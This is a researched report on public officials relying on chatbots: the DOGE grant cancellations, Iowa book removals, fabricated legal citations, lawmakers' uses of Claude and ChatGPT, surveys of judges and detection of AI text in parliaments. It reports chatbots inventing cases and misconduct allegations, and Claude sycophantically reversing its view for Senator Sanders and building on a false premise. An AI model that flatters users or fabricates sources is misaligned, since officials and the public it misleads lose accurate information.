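The government argued in court that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026. She compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. DOGE had picked the tool and written the question. The Miami Herald reported that she also found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

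McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Congress had given the power over grants to the NEH, so DOGE's cancellations would have been unlawful even if every one of the chatbot's labels had been accurate.

Her ruling on responsibility is more useful for future cases. If an agency could blame its chatbot, it could avoid constitutional limits by having software make its decisions. An official who leaves a term undefined, as Fox did with DEI, has still chosen to let the software define it.

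McMahon blocked the government from carrying out the cancellations, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The grants were worth more than $100 million. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* says the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection. The scholars' groups have a separate appeal about the closing of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) said the court would hear that appeal on 29 May.

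### Library books in Iowa

Two years before the NEH cancellations, the school district in Mason City, Iowa, had used ChatGPT for a similar but smaller job, choosing library books to remove. A new state law required schools to remove library books that depicted sex acts. The assistant superintendent entered about 50 commonly banned titles into ChatGPT, and the district removed 19 books, according to Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*. One of the 19 was Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

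The district took more care over its question than Fox did. School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books* describes how administrators began with a list of books challenged elsewhere and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in its libraries, the district asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) quotes this phrase, which comes from the law. The wording therefore left ChatGPT less to interpret than "DEI" did.

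The method was weak because the administrators gave ChatGPT only titles, so it had to rely on what it had learned about each book in training. That might include reviews, summaries and study guides for a famous novel, but very little for a lesser-known one. If a lesser-known book appeared on a list of banned titles, that could also make ChatGPT more likely to answer "yes", regardless of the book's contents.

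A wrong answer would be hard to notice, whether it removed a book the law allowed or left the district in breach of that law. Someone would have to read the book to find out, which is the work the district was trying to avoid. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books* (Hagy, 2023) quotes the district as explaining that it had "more important things to do".

That explanation deserves some sympathy, because the legislature had given schools a large reading task and the district was open about how it handled it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Ban Books Only Makes the Problem Worse*, from the free-expression group PEN America, called the decision "deeply misguided" and warned that chatbots can miss context and intent. PEN America also thinks there is no good method for banning books, so part of its complaint is about the law. To carry out the task without reading every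 book in full, the district could have used ChatGPT to suggest which passages to look at, and had a librarian read only those before removing a book. The librarian would have discovered any invented passage when looking for it.

### A precedent that nobody can find

The evidence of chatbot use is weaker in the US Justice Department case. Izzeddin Daghra was in immigration detention when an immigration judge granted him release on a $35,000 bond. The government kept him detained by putting the bond on hold while it appealed, and he went to a federal court in Michigan. In a brief filed in May 2026, the government argued that the court had no authority to intervene. It cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Michigan.

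In July Chief Judge Hala Jarbou wrote that the page cited in the brief held an unrelated ruling about commercial arbitration, not the case the brief named. She could find no federal case with that name or containing the words the brief quoted. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) quotes her conclusion that generative AI had "likely" produced the citation.

Her inference is reasonable, because a false name combined with a false quotation is typical of chatbots, while a lawyer's mistyped page number would still lead to a real case. But it is unconfirmed, since nobody has reported an admission, a saved prompt or the name of a product. The government's filings carried the name of Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, but that doesn't show who drafted the brief or who should have checked it.

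The West Midlands case suggests that such inferences can be right but are not always reliable. There, too, outsiders first saw only a false statement of a kind that chatbots often make. The chief constable twice gave MPs a different explanation, but a chatbot turned out to be the source. Another error in the same police report, that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, seems to have come from a person.

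Jarbou imposed no sanction but warned the government to keep nonexistent cases out of its future filings. She dismissed the case after the hold on Daghra's bond had expired and the government confirmed that he could pay it and go home. *Taylor v. Hott* therefore doesn't seem to have affected the result. If she had trusted the citation, she might have refused to consider whether the government could keep him in detention.

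## How do lawmakers use chatbot answers?

Lawmakers have more freedom than judges to choose what they rely on. A senator doesn't have to give reasons for a vote and may take advice from anyone, so a chatbot's answer can influence a law without appearing in any file. Most known cases became public because a lawmaker talked about using a chatbot or an office copied too much of an answer. The chatbot supplied only wording in some cases and facts or opinions in others. In two cases, its answers reached the public or a parliament as something like testimony.

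### Borrowed words

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual US defence bill. The first line of the accompanying summary included a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded:" because one of her staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer without editing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* quotes Luna's reaction: "Not a shocker". She added that most staff use such tools and that nothing illegal had happened.

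Claude seems to have supplied only the wording of a summary, which has no legal force. But members faced hundreds of amendments to this bill, and a busy colleague might read only the summary. The garbled line also described something as "Identical to H.R. 100", a bill from an earlier Congress. Checking that factual claim means comparing two legal texts.

In June 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, read a chatbot's notes aloud during a speech about the office of the province's advocate. After a sentence on public confidence, he continued, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", according to Free Press Journal's *Caught On Mic* (2026). He did this three times, according to Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* (2026). Few people noticed until a clip spread online in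 July. Oliver then confirmed that he had prepared the speech with AI, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026).

The note offered to replace "a series of short points", so the chatbot was rewriting an earlier draft. If the points were Oliver's own, the chatbot changed only the wording. Some online critics said that a lawyer who did this in a court filing would face sanctions, but courts mostly punish lawyers for citing false cases, and the stray notes were harmless in themselves. It is more worrying that Oliver evidently hadn't read the speech carefully, because he might not have noticed if the rewrite had changed his meaning.

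Other lawmakers do check what chatbots write for them. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish MP, wrote that he chooses the subject and evidence for his AI-drafted speeches and checks that the result "accords with what I want to achieve" (quoted in Min, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT*). This check should catch a change of meaning, but it could easily miss a false statistic that supports his argument.

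In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city's water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters. The Independent reports that he put the result to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them that ChatGPT had written it. They approved it unanimously, and it took effect on 23 November, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. Rosário then revealed how it had been written.

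ChatGPT's role was mostly drafting, because Rosário had chosen the policy himself. But Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the text also included suggestions from the chatbot. Even a small addition to an ordinance can change somebody's rights, so ChatGPT may also have influenced the policy a little.

Singh (2023) reports in *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* that the council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called the episode a "dangerous precedent". Rosário argued that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. He may have been right that his colleagues would have rejected a sensible measure out of prejudice, but in arguing this he conceded that they would have wanted to know. They could at least read the text before voting, and their vote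 made it law, whoever had written it. According to To Vima, Rosário had deliberately picked a boring subject that would pass easily, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how carefully a council would read a chatbot's draft on a contested subject.

### Facts on request

Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, talks to ChatGPT on long drives across his state about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. He told reporters it was "kind of like you can sit there and talk to an expert". He accepts that the answers may not be entirely correct but thinks they "put you on the right path".

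Tuberville is asking for facts and perhaps explanations. A spoken answer is hard to check because a listener in a car has no links to open and may later remember the claim but not its source. Health insurance rules depend on exact ages, dates and amounts, so a broadly correct answer can still mislead someone writing a law.

Senator Angus King of Maine used a chatbot under more time pressure than Tuberville, but with a better safeguard. During an April 2026 hearing with the energy secretary, Chris Wright, King asked Claude for details of wind and solar capacity before questioning Wright about cancelled projects, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*. King is wary of Claude's analysis but finds it "very useful" for data. He had little time to look the figures up elsewhere, but unlike anyone on Tuberville's drives, Wright had every reason to correct a wrong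 figure, and his department could supply the right one.

While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Of the factual queries, this is the one most closely tied to a law. The question is hard to answer because investors often buy through subsidiaries whose names reveal little. A chatbot might name the cities that get the most press coverage instead of those with the most purchases. There is no report that the answer shaped any part of the bill, and Flood could have used it only to decide where to look.

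On 6 July 2026, the first day of Philippine Vice President Sara Duterte's impeachment trial, senators disagreed about who should preside. Senator Robin Padilla, a former actor with a degree in criminology, said he had asked Google for help with the legal terms, so he may not have used a chatbot. He supported the argument that the Senate's president should preside. Interaksyon's *Robin draws criticism after sharing he used search engine during impeachment trial* (2026) explains that the constitution doesn't say this. It names the chief justice to preside over a president's trial and otherwise lets the Senate make its own rules.

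Google often shows a machine-written answer above its links, though reports describe it as a search engine. Senator Padilla's remark doesn't make clear whether he relied on that answer, which would make his case similar to Tuberville's, or followed a link to the constitution, as any clerk would. He may not have paid attention to the difference. The difference matters more here than in ordinary debate because senators at an impeachment trial act as judges. Some critics asked why he hadn't turned to his taxpayer-funded staff.

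### Advice and second opinions

When Peter Kyle was the UK's technology secretary, he asked ChatGPT which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and why British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. *New Scientist* revealed the queries in 2025. The podcast question was harmless, since a press officer might have suggested a similar list. The question about businesses asked for a judgement on a problem his own department was supposed to address. ChatGPT could list common explanations, but it couldn't observe which of them was holding back a particular firm. The company that makes ChatGPT also benefits when businesses adopt AI. Nothing suggests that this slanted the answer, but a minister would normally take such an interest into account when hearing from a company.

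Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for "a second opinion". He gave two examples of what he asked, a factual question about what others had done and a question of judgement about whether "we" should think the complete opposite.

Critics replied that Swedes had not elected ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that Kristersson might base decisions on false information or give state secrets to an American company. His press secretary answered that nothing sensitive went into the chatbot, which served as "a sounding board".

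The complaint that Swedes didn't elect a chatbot is too broad on its own. They didn't elect the prime minister's economists either, and he would be a worse prime minister if he ignored them. The complaint would be fair if Kristersson adopted a chatbot's answers because he had no view of his own, but his remarks don't show that. Asking for the opposite case is a fairly good way to use a system that tends to agree with its user. The answer is still weaker than a second doctor's opinion, because a second doctor examines the patient independently, while the chatbot's information about Sweden's problem comes only from Kristersson and its sources.

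### Sanders questions Claude

On 19 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont and a prominent critic of the AI industry, published a nine-minute video in which he interviewed Claude, which answered aloud. Carvão (2026) describes Sanders at one end of a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. The video had more than two million views within days, according to Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026).

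Sanders gave Claude his name and then asked it leading questions. He asked how much of the information AI collects is used, and "what would surprise the American people" about how companies gather it. Claude listed browsing history, location, purchases and how long someone pauses on a web page. When he asked what the goal was, Claude began its answer with "Money, Senator".

Mike Masnick objects in the Techdirt article that this describes data brokers and advertising companies better than it describes Anthropic, which mainly sells subscriptions and access to its models. Claude's answer referred only to "companies", which would be too vague for legislation because a law on selling personal data would be quite different from one on training AI.

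The exchange that drew the most attention was about a moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders had already proposed. Claude first described trade-offs and suggested that strict rules on data collection might be better. Sanders replied that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such rules. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and called a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

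Sanders had given Claude a new reason to change its answer, and the reason had some basis, though Masnick treats the reversal as plain sycophancy. International Business Times UK notes that one investment firm and OpenAI's president had together announced $100 million for a political committee opposing strict AI regulation. A human adviser might also drop a proposal on learning that it could not pass. But the same reason counts against a moratorium, since an industry that can pay to defeat privacy rules can presumably pay to defeat a ban on data centres. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, an admiring article, gave Sanders's ban little chance of passing because politicians fear the industry's election spending. Claude did not raise this problem, though a competent adviser would have.

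Other people soon tried to get different answers. Gizmodo describes a user who found that Claude admitted to large-scale data collection when "Sanders" asked, but played it down when "Trump" did. This was a single comparison, so it can't rule out ordinary variation between runs. Masnick told Claude that he wanted to show how silly the exercise was, then interviewed it, and it criticised Sanders's questions. At one point he mistakenly told Claude that Sanders had called it naive. Sanders never used the word, which came from Claude's own answer. Claude didn't correct the mistake and built on it, which supports Masnick's argument better than the answers he highlighted.

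*‘Old Man Yells at Claude’*, an article on the conservative site RedState, complains that Senator Sanders treated Claude's replies as "something closer to sworn testimony". It argues that worries about data collection are no truer because Claude repeats them. A useful witness has first-hand knowledge and risks punishment for lying, but Claude had no inside view of how companies handle data and risked nothing. Gizmodo suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may one day have to account for Claude's answers before Congress. If he does, the answers would be evidence of how Claude responds to a senator, but Congress would still need other evidence of what Anthropic does with data.

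Sanders defended his interview with Claude as a way to learn, telling NOTUS that "you can't understand what you're talking about" without a sense of the technology. The New Republic described the interview as an attempt to dramatise AI and start a public conversation. Gizmodo's writer found the claims unoriginal but thought Sanders was at least keeping the issue in view. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged Claude "pretty good on the issues" in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026).

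This defence is partly right. Sanders didn't get his policy from Claude, and he kept Claude's first answer in the video even though he disliked it, so viewers could see it change. His privacy concerns don't depend on the interview. But a video staged like a hearing encourages viewers to treat Claude's agreement as independent support, and the moratorium exchange shows that this agreement was weak evidence. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later announced a moratorium bill.

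### False accusations sent to a parliament

In a 2023 submission to an inquiry, four Australian accounting academics called for tougher regulation of the big four accounting firms. One of them, James Guthrie, had used Google's chatbot Bard, which he had started using only that week, and it invented case studies of misconduct. The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023) reports that the submission linked KPMG to a "7-Eleven wage theft scandal" in which several partners had supposedly resigned. The submission also accused Deloitte of falsifying the accounts of Patisserie Valerie, a company Deloitte had never audited.

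The submission also stated that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction company, were suing Deloitte over its audits. According to Information Age, Deloitte had never audited Probuild but had been its administrator. A reader who vaguely remembered seeing the two names together would have had little reason to doubt the accusation.

*AI is no substitute for traditional research* (Ravlic, 2023) notes that the submission went to parliament's joint committee on corporations and financial services, though many reports call this a Senate inquiry. Parliament published it under parliamentary privilege, which lets witnesses accuse powerful firms without being sued for defamation. The firms therefore couldn't sue over the invented scandals and wrote letters of complaint instead. The academics apologised, and parliament agreed to remove the false passages. Guthrie accepted the blame but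 maintained that the group's main arguments still stood.

The academics had named Bard in their original submission, but Parliament still published it. Senator Richard Colbeck later questioned how much committee staff can check, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*. The firms caught these errors because they knew whose accounts they had audited. If a submission cites an invented academic study that makes no accusations, there may be no one to complain. According to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*, a later Guardian analysis found dozens of submissions that invented sources or misdescribed real research. Some committee reports had already cited submissions in which most of the sources appeared to be hallucinations, so lawmakers who rely on those reports may be relying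 on chatbot output even if they have never used a chatbot.

### Haven't lawmakers always had help?

Amber Hulse, a Republican in South Dakota's state senate, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches, constituents' emails and drafting bills. Without it, she might have to depend on a lobbyist's briefing or do less research. The case for chatbots is strongest where lawmakers, like Hulse, have little other help. Lawmakers relied on others for such work before chatbots. Aides have written speeches for members of Congress for almost as long as Congress has existed, and lobbyists have long supplied lawmakers with facts, arguments and draft bills.

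One difference between aides and chatbots is that a lawmaker can question or fire an aide. This matters less when the aide uses a chatbot. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, tells her staff that they are "personally responsible" for any information they give her. Her rule gives them a reason to check a chatbot's answer, but it can't help when a senator asks the chatbot directly, as Tuberville and King do.

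A lobbyist's bias is also easier to allow for than a chatbot's. A lawmaker who hears from a bank knows which way the advice will lean and can invite a consumer group to reply. A chatbot's answer may lean towards whatever the lawmaker already thinks, which is harder to notice. Aides flatter their bosses too, but colleagues may contradict them. The companies that make chatbots also have their own interests, and Congress regulates those companies. In the best-documented exchange, however, Claude's answer endorsed a halt to building data centres, against its maker's apparent interest.

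Chatbots also let lawmakers produce more written work than their aides would have time for. In 2024 the Swedish opposition politician Olle Thorell had ChatGPT draft 180 written questions for ministers, according to Min. Ministers must answer such questions within a set time, and critics accused him of overburdening ministers' staff, though each question may have been reasonable on its own.

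## How common is official reliance on chatbots?

Nobody knows how often officials rely on chatbots, and the known incidents in courts, police forces and parliaments aren't enough to estimate it. They became public because somebody disclosed the use, as Newsom did, or because something went wrong. If a judge uses a chatbot without saying so, the use stays hidden when the answer is right or when no party notices that it is wrong. Ten known scandals could come from a thousand uses, if one in a hundred went publicly wrong, or from a million, if one in a hundred thousand did.

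Choosing between those possibilities requires knowing the total amount of use, and public bodies mostly don't collect that figure. In England and Wales, judges' informal use of AI falls outside any pilot or similar process, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026).

Researchers have asked judges about their habits, searched parliamentary documents for chatbot prose, and counted the errors that courts noticed. None of these methods measures deference, because none records how much weight an official gave to a chatbot's answer. For example, a text detector would probably miss an opinion that an official took from a chatbot and rewrote in her own words, but it may flag an opinion she formed herself if a chatbot tidied the grammar.

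### What federal judges report

The best survey covers US federal judges. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, trial and appeals court judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of those who replied, 69 (61.6%) had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

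| Tool | Ever used in judicial work | Used weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research features | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel, a legal assistant | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 0% |

Judges prefer products built for lawyers, which search a database of real cases, so the 61.6% figure overstates how many consult a general chatbot. At least 28.6% had done so, since that many had used ChatGPT, though none used it daily.

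The most common task was legal research, which 30.0% of judges reported, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft rulings and other case documents, and 2.7% used it to edit them. Five judges said they used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". Those answers are the survey's closest measure of deference, but the questionnaire didn't explain either phrase. A judge who reads an AI summary of the law just before ruling might have ticked only "legal research".

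The judges' answers weren't always consistent either. When the survey asked about tasks, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. The share of judges using AI was therefore 62% or 49%, depending on the question. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges who seldom use the tools may have forgotten doing so. Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

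Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. They reported that somebody in 39.8% of chambers used AI for legal research, but some said they didn't know what their staff did. The intern in New Jersey used ChatGPT against Neals's policy, so judges' answers probably understate staff use. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

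A third of the judges permit AI in their chambers, and some of those encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. Chambers in different categories may have nearly the same rule. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while one who "permitted and encouraged" it forbids using it to write orders.

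### How far off could the survey be?

With 112 replies, chance alone could easily move the result by about 9 percentage points, so the 61.6% figure means roughly 53% to 71%. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of replies. For p = 50%, it gives 9.3 points, or 9.0 after adjusting for the total of only 1,738 judges.

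That range isn't enough, because the 112 judges who answered weren't a random sample. Linna, quoted in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, says random sampling provides "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges, but only the invitations were random. Answering was voluntary, and 390 of the invited judges didn't.

If none of the 390 judges who did not respond had used AI, the share among all 502 would be 69/502, or about 14%. If all of them had, it would be 459/502, or about 91%. The same calculation for weekly or daily use gives a range of 5% to 83%. These extremes are not believable, but ruling them out requires some assumption about the judges who did not respond.

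It isn't clear in which direction the survey is biased. Judges who use AI may have been more interested in the survey, or they may have been reluctant to admit using AI a few weeks after Neals and Wingate had to explain their errors. Four judges replied by email only to say that they didn't use AI, so at least some non-users wanted to be counted. Weighting each type of judge by how many there are changes the result only slightly, to about 63%, but that figure relies on just six appeals judges, all of whom had used a tool.

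The survey is also a year old, and use has probably grown since. It doesn't cover state judges, who make up most of the judges in the United States.

In 2024, a survey by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, found that about half of judges and court staff had some experience of generative AI (Justen, 2026). This is close to the American figure, but it combines judges with staff, and having tried a tool is weak evidence of relying on it. In later answers from the courts themselves, most said they moderately promote AI, but formal policies on personal use by judges and staff are lacking, according to the minutes of a committee meeting (CNJ, 2025).

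### Chatbot prose in two parliaments

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one text detector for Swedish parliamentary motions and another for written statements in the UK Parliament. Unlike surveys, these detectors don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer.

They started with 1,400 texts from each country, all from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Gemini summarised each one, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the new texts for Sweden, while GPT-5 mini wrote half of those in the UK training set. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few points and asks for a full draft.

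The detector learned a weight for each word and pair of words, positive for those more typical of the chatbot versions and negative for those more typical of the originals. It adds up the weights in a new text and classes the text as AI-generated if the total is zero or more. For example, "United Kingdom" has a positive weight and "UK" a negative one. A single word seldom changes the result. In one sample paragraph, replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" reduced the total from 13.6 to 8.8, still far above zero.

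Suvanto and colleagues then ran the detectors on texts from 2021 onwards. They skipped very short paragraphs and those with totals too close to zero, and flagged a document if at least one of the remaining paragraphs looked AI-generated.

| Share of documents flagged | Swedish motions | UK written statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 0.99% (2021–22) | 2.35% (2021) |
| The following period | 1.66% (2022–23) | 3.51% (2022) |
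| Latest period | 9.43% (2025–26) | 15.45% (to 29 April 2026) |

Everything flagged before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly a false alarm, so those years can be used to correct the later figures. Let p be the true share of documents with chatbot text and f the share of human documents that the detector wrongly flags. If the detector catches every real case, the observed share is p + (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives:

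p = (observed − f) / (1 − f)

For Sweden this is (9.43 − 0.99) / (100 − 0.99), or 8.5%, and for the UK it is 13.4%. The more cautious estimates, about 8% and 12%, also count every flag in the following period as a false alarm, although some of those documents came after ChatGPT's release.

The correction assumes that the detector misses nothing, which is unlikely. If it caught only 80% of real cases, the estimates using the earliest period would rise to about 11% and 17%. The correction also assumes that the false alarm rate has stayed the same. That rate could have risen because of new topics, or because people who read a lot of chatbot prose started to write like it. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which applies similar methods to government documents, notes that detectors can fail when the kind of text changes or somebody paraphrases the text, and can flag some groups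 of writers more than others.

A stricter test classed each document as a whole and produced only one false alarm per country in the earliest period. It flagged 6.5% of Swedish motions in the latest session and 2.1% of British statements. The Swedish increase therefore looks well supported, but much of the British one depends on single paragraphs, which are easier to misjudge.

None of the documents disclosed any use of a chatbot. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model", and read every text that contained one. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the number of AI-assisted motions in Sweden at around 300 in the last session. That figure excludes motions of under 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the recent files.

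The headline about MPs fits Sweden better than Britain. Written statements at Westminster come from ministers, and civil servants usually draft them, so the British figure probably reflects chatbot use in government departments more than among ordinary members. The detector cannot show who used the chatbot in either country, or whether the chatbot supplied the facts and arguments or only the phrasing.

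### The errors that courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the best-known list of AI errors in court. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list leaves out fake citations that no court discussed.

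A case therefore enters Charlotin's data only if a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it in a decision that Charlotin or one of his contributors could find. In June, his data included about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026), although state courts hear far more cases. Federal rulings are easier to search, which probably explains much of the gap. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

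The quarterly count has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but the recent figures could still rise, because many cases seem to be added long after the decision. The database has grown by about 1,600 cases since late December, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. Better models could also produce fewer invented cases and more subtle misquotations, which judges are less likely to notice.

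Very few entries concern officials. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, including government lawyers. About 20 involved neither, and these include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. A few of the 587 may also involve judges, because an entry can name both a lawyer and a judge.

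In an early May copy of the worldwide list, Charlotin named a judge in two of the 50 newest entries and an arbitrator in a third. One of the judges' entries was the Indian insolvency order against Essel Infraprojects. In the other, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The arbitrator's entry was a Quebec award that a court annulled because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

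These small numbers don't show that judges make fewer such errors than lawyers do. Judges can write about a lawyer's fake citation in their next ruling, but a judge's own fake citation usually gets into the list only if a higher court discusses it, and most rulings are never appealed. A judge's correction may not be enough to get the error listed either. The footnote in Neals's corrected opinion mentions only a "preliminary draft", so on its own it wouldn't meet Charlotin's definition.

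## How accurate are the answers, and do people check them?

Researchers measure how often chatbots are wrong by asking them questions with known answers, because lists of court errors can't show this. Scores have risen a lot since 2024, but the best systems still score between 80% and 90% in broad tests of legal questions. The harm these errors do depends on whether readers notice them. In the most detailed experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers, although the questions were puzzles and the people weren't officials.

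### Legal research tests since 2024

Two Stanford studies from 2024 still shape the debate. One asked public chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). As a remedy, legal publishers offered products that search a database of real law before answering. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The other study, *Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), tested three of these products. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

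Those figures are now history, since the publishers have replaced or rebuilt the products, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out. The newer ones haven't ended the problem. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*

The evidence most favourable to chatbots comes from *VLAIR*, a study by the benchmarking company Vals AI. In July 2025, testers put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the legal products 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire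 press release from Alexi, one of the companies tested.

The lawyers were probably better than that score suggests. Their answers were shorter and lost marks for leaving out points in the model answer, but they got fewer zeros than the AI products. They also beat the products on four of the ten types of question, mostly where context or judgement mattered. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* criticised the absence of the market leaders. Any company could also withdraw its product before publication, which tends to remove bad results. The test is still useful because it compares AI with people, and an official who refuses to use a chatbot because it is wrong a fifth of the time should consider how often an unaided clerk is wrong.

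Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* shows Claude Fable 5 with the top score, 88.56%, on 1 October 2026 on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. A Gemini model from February still ranked fourth, so recent progress on this test looks slow. This may be due more to the test than to the models, because experts dispute the answers to some legal questions.

Models score below these averages on some legal tasks. Three leading models of mid-2026 scored between 74.5% and 85.1% on 47 LegalBench questions about hearsay, according to *Confidently Wrong*, though with so few questions each mistake lowers a score by about two points. Local facts are harder still. In a test of 23 models covered by EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.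 Models are also more likely to give false references to precedents than to statutes. When two older OpenAI models sat the written part of Japan's bar exam, 66.9% of their references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). That fits the theory that models are least reliable on whatever appears rarely in their training text. This is a problem for officials, who often need an obscure ruling or a fact about one town.

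### Invented sources and misdescribed ones

Newer models don't always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the last model tested.

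Even when only a few per cent of citations are false, many documents can contain at least one. If false citations fell at random, a GPT-5.1 draft with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing one or more, compared with 12% for the best GPT-4o version. Real errors probably cluster, so more drafts would have none. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each draft takes longer to check.

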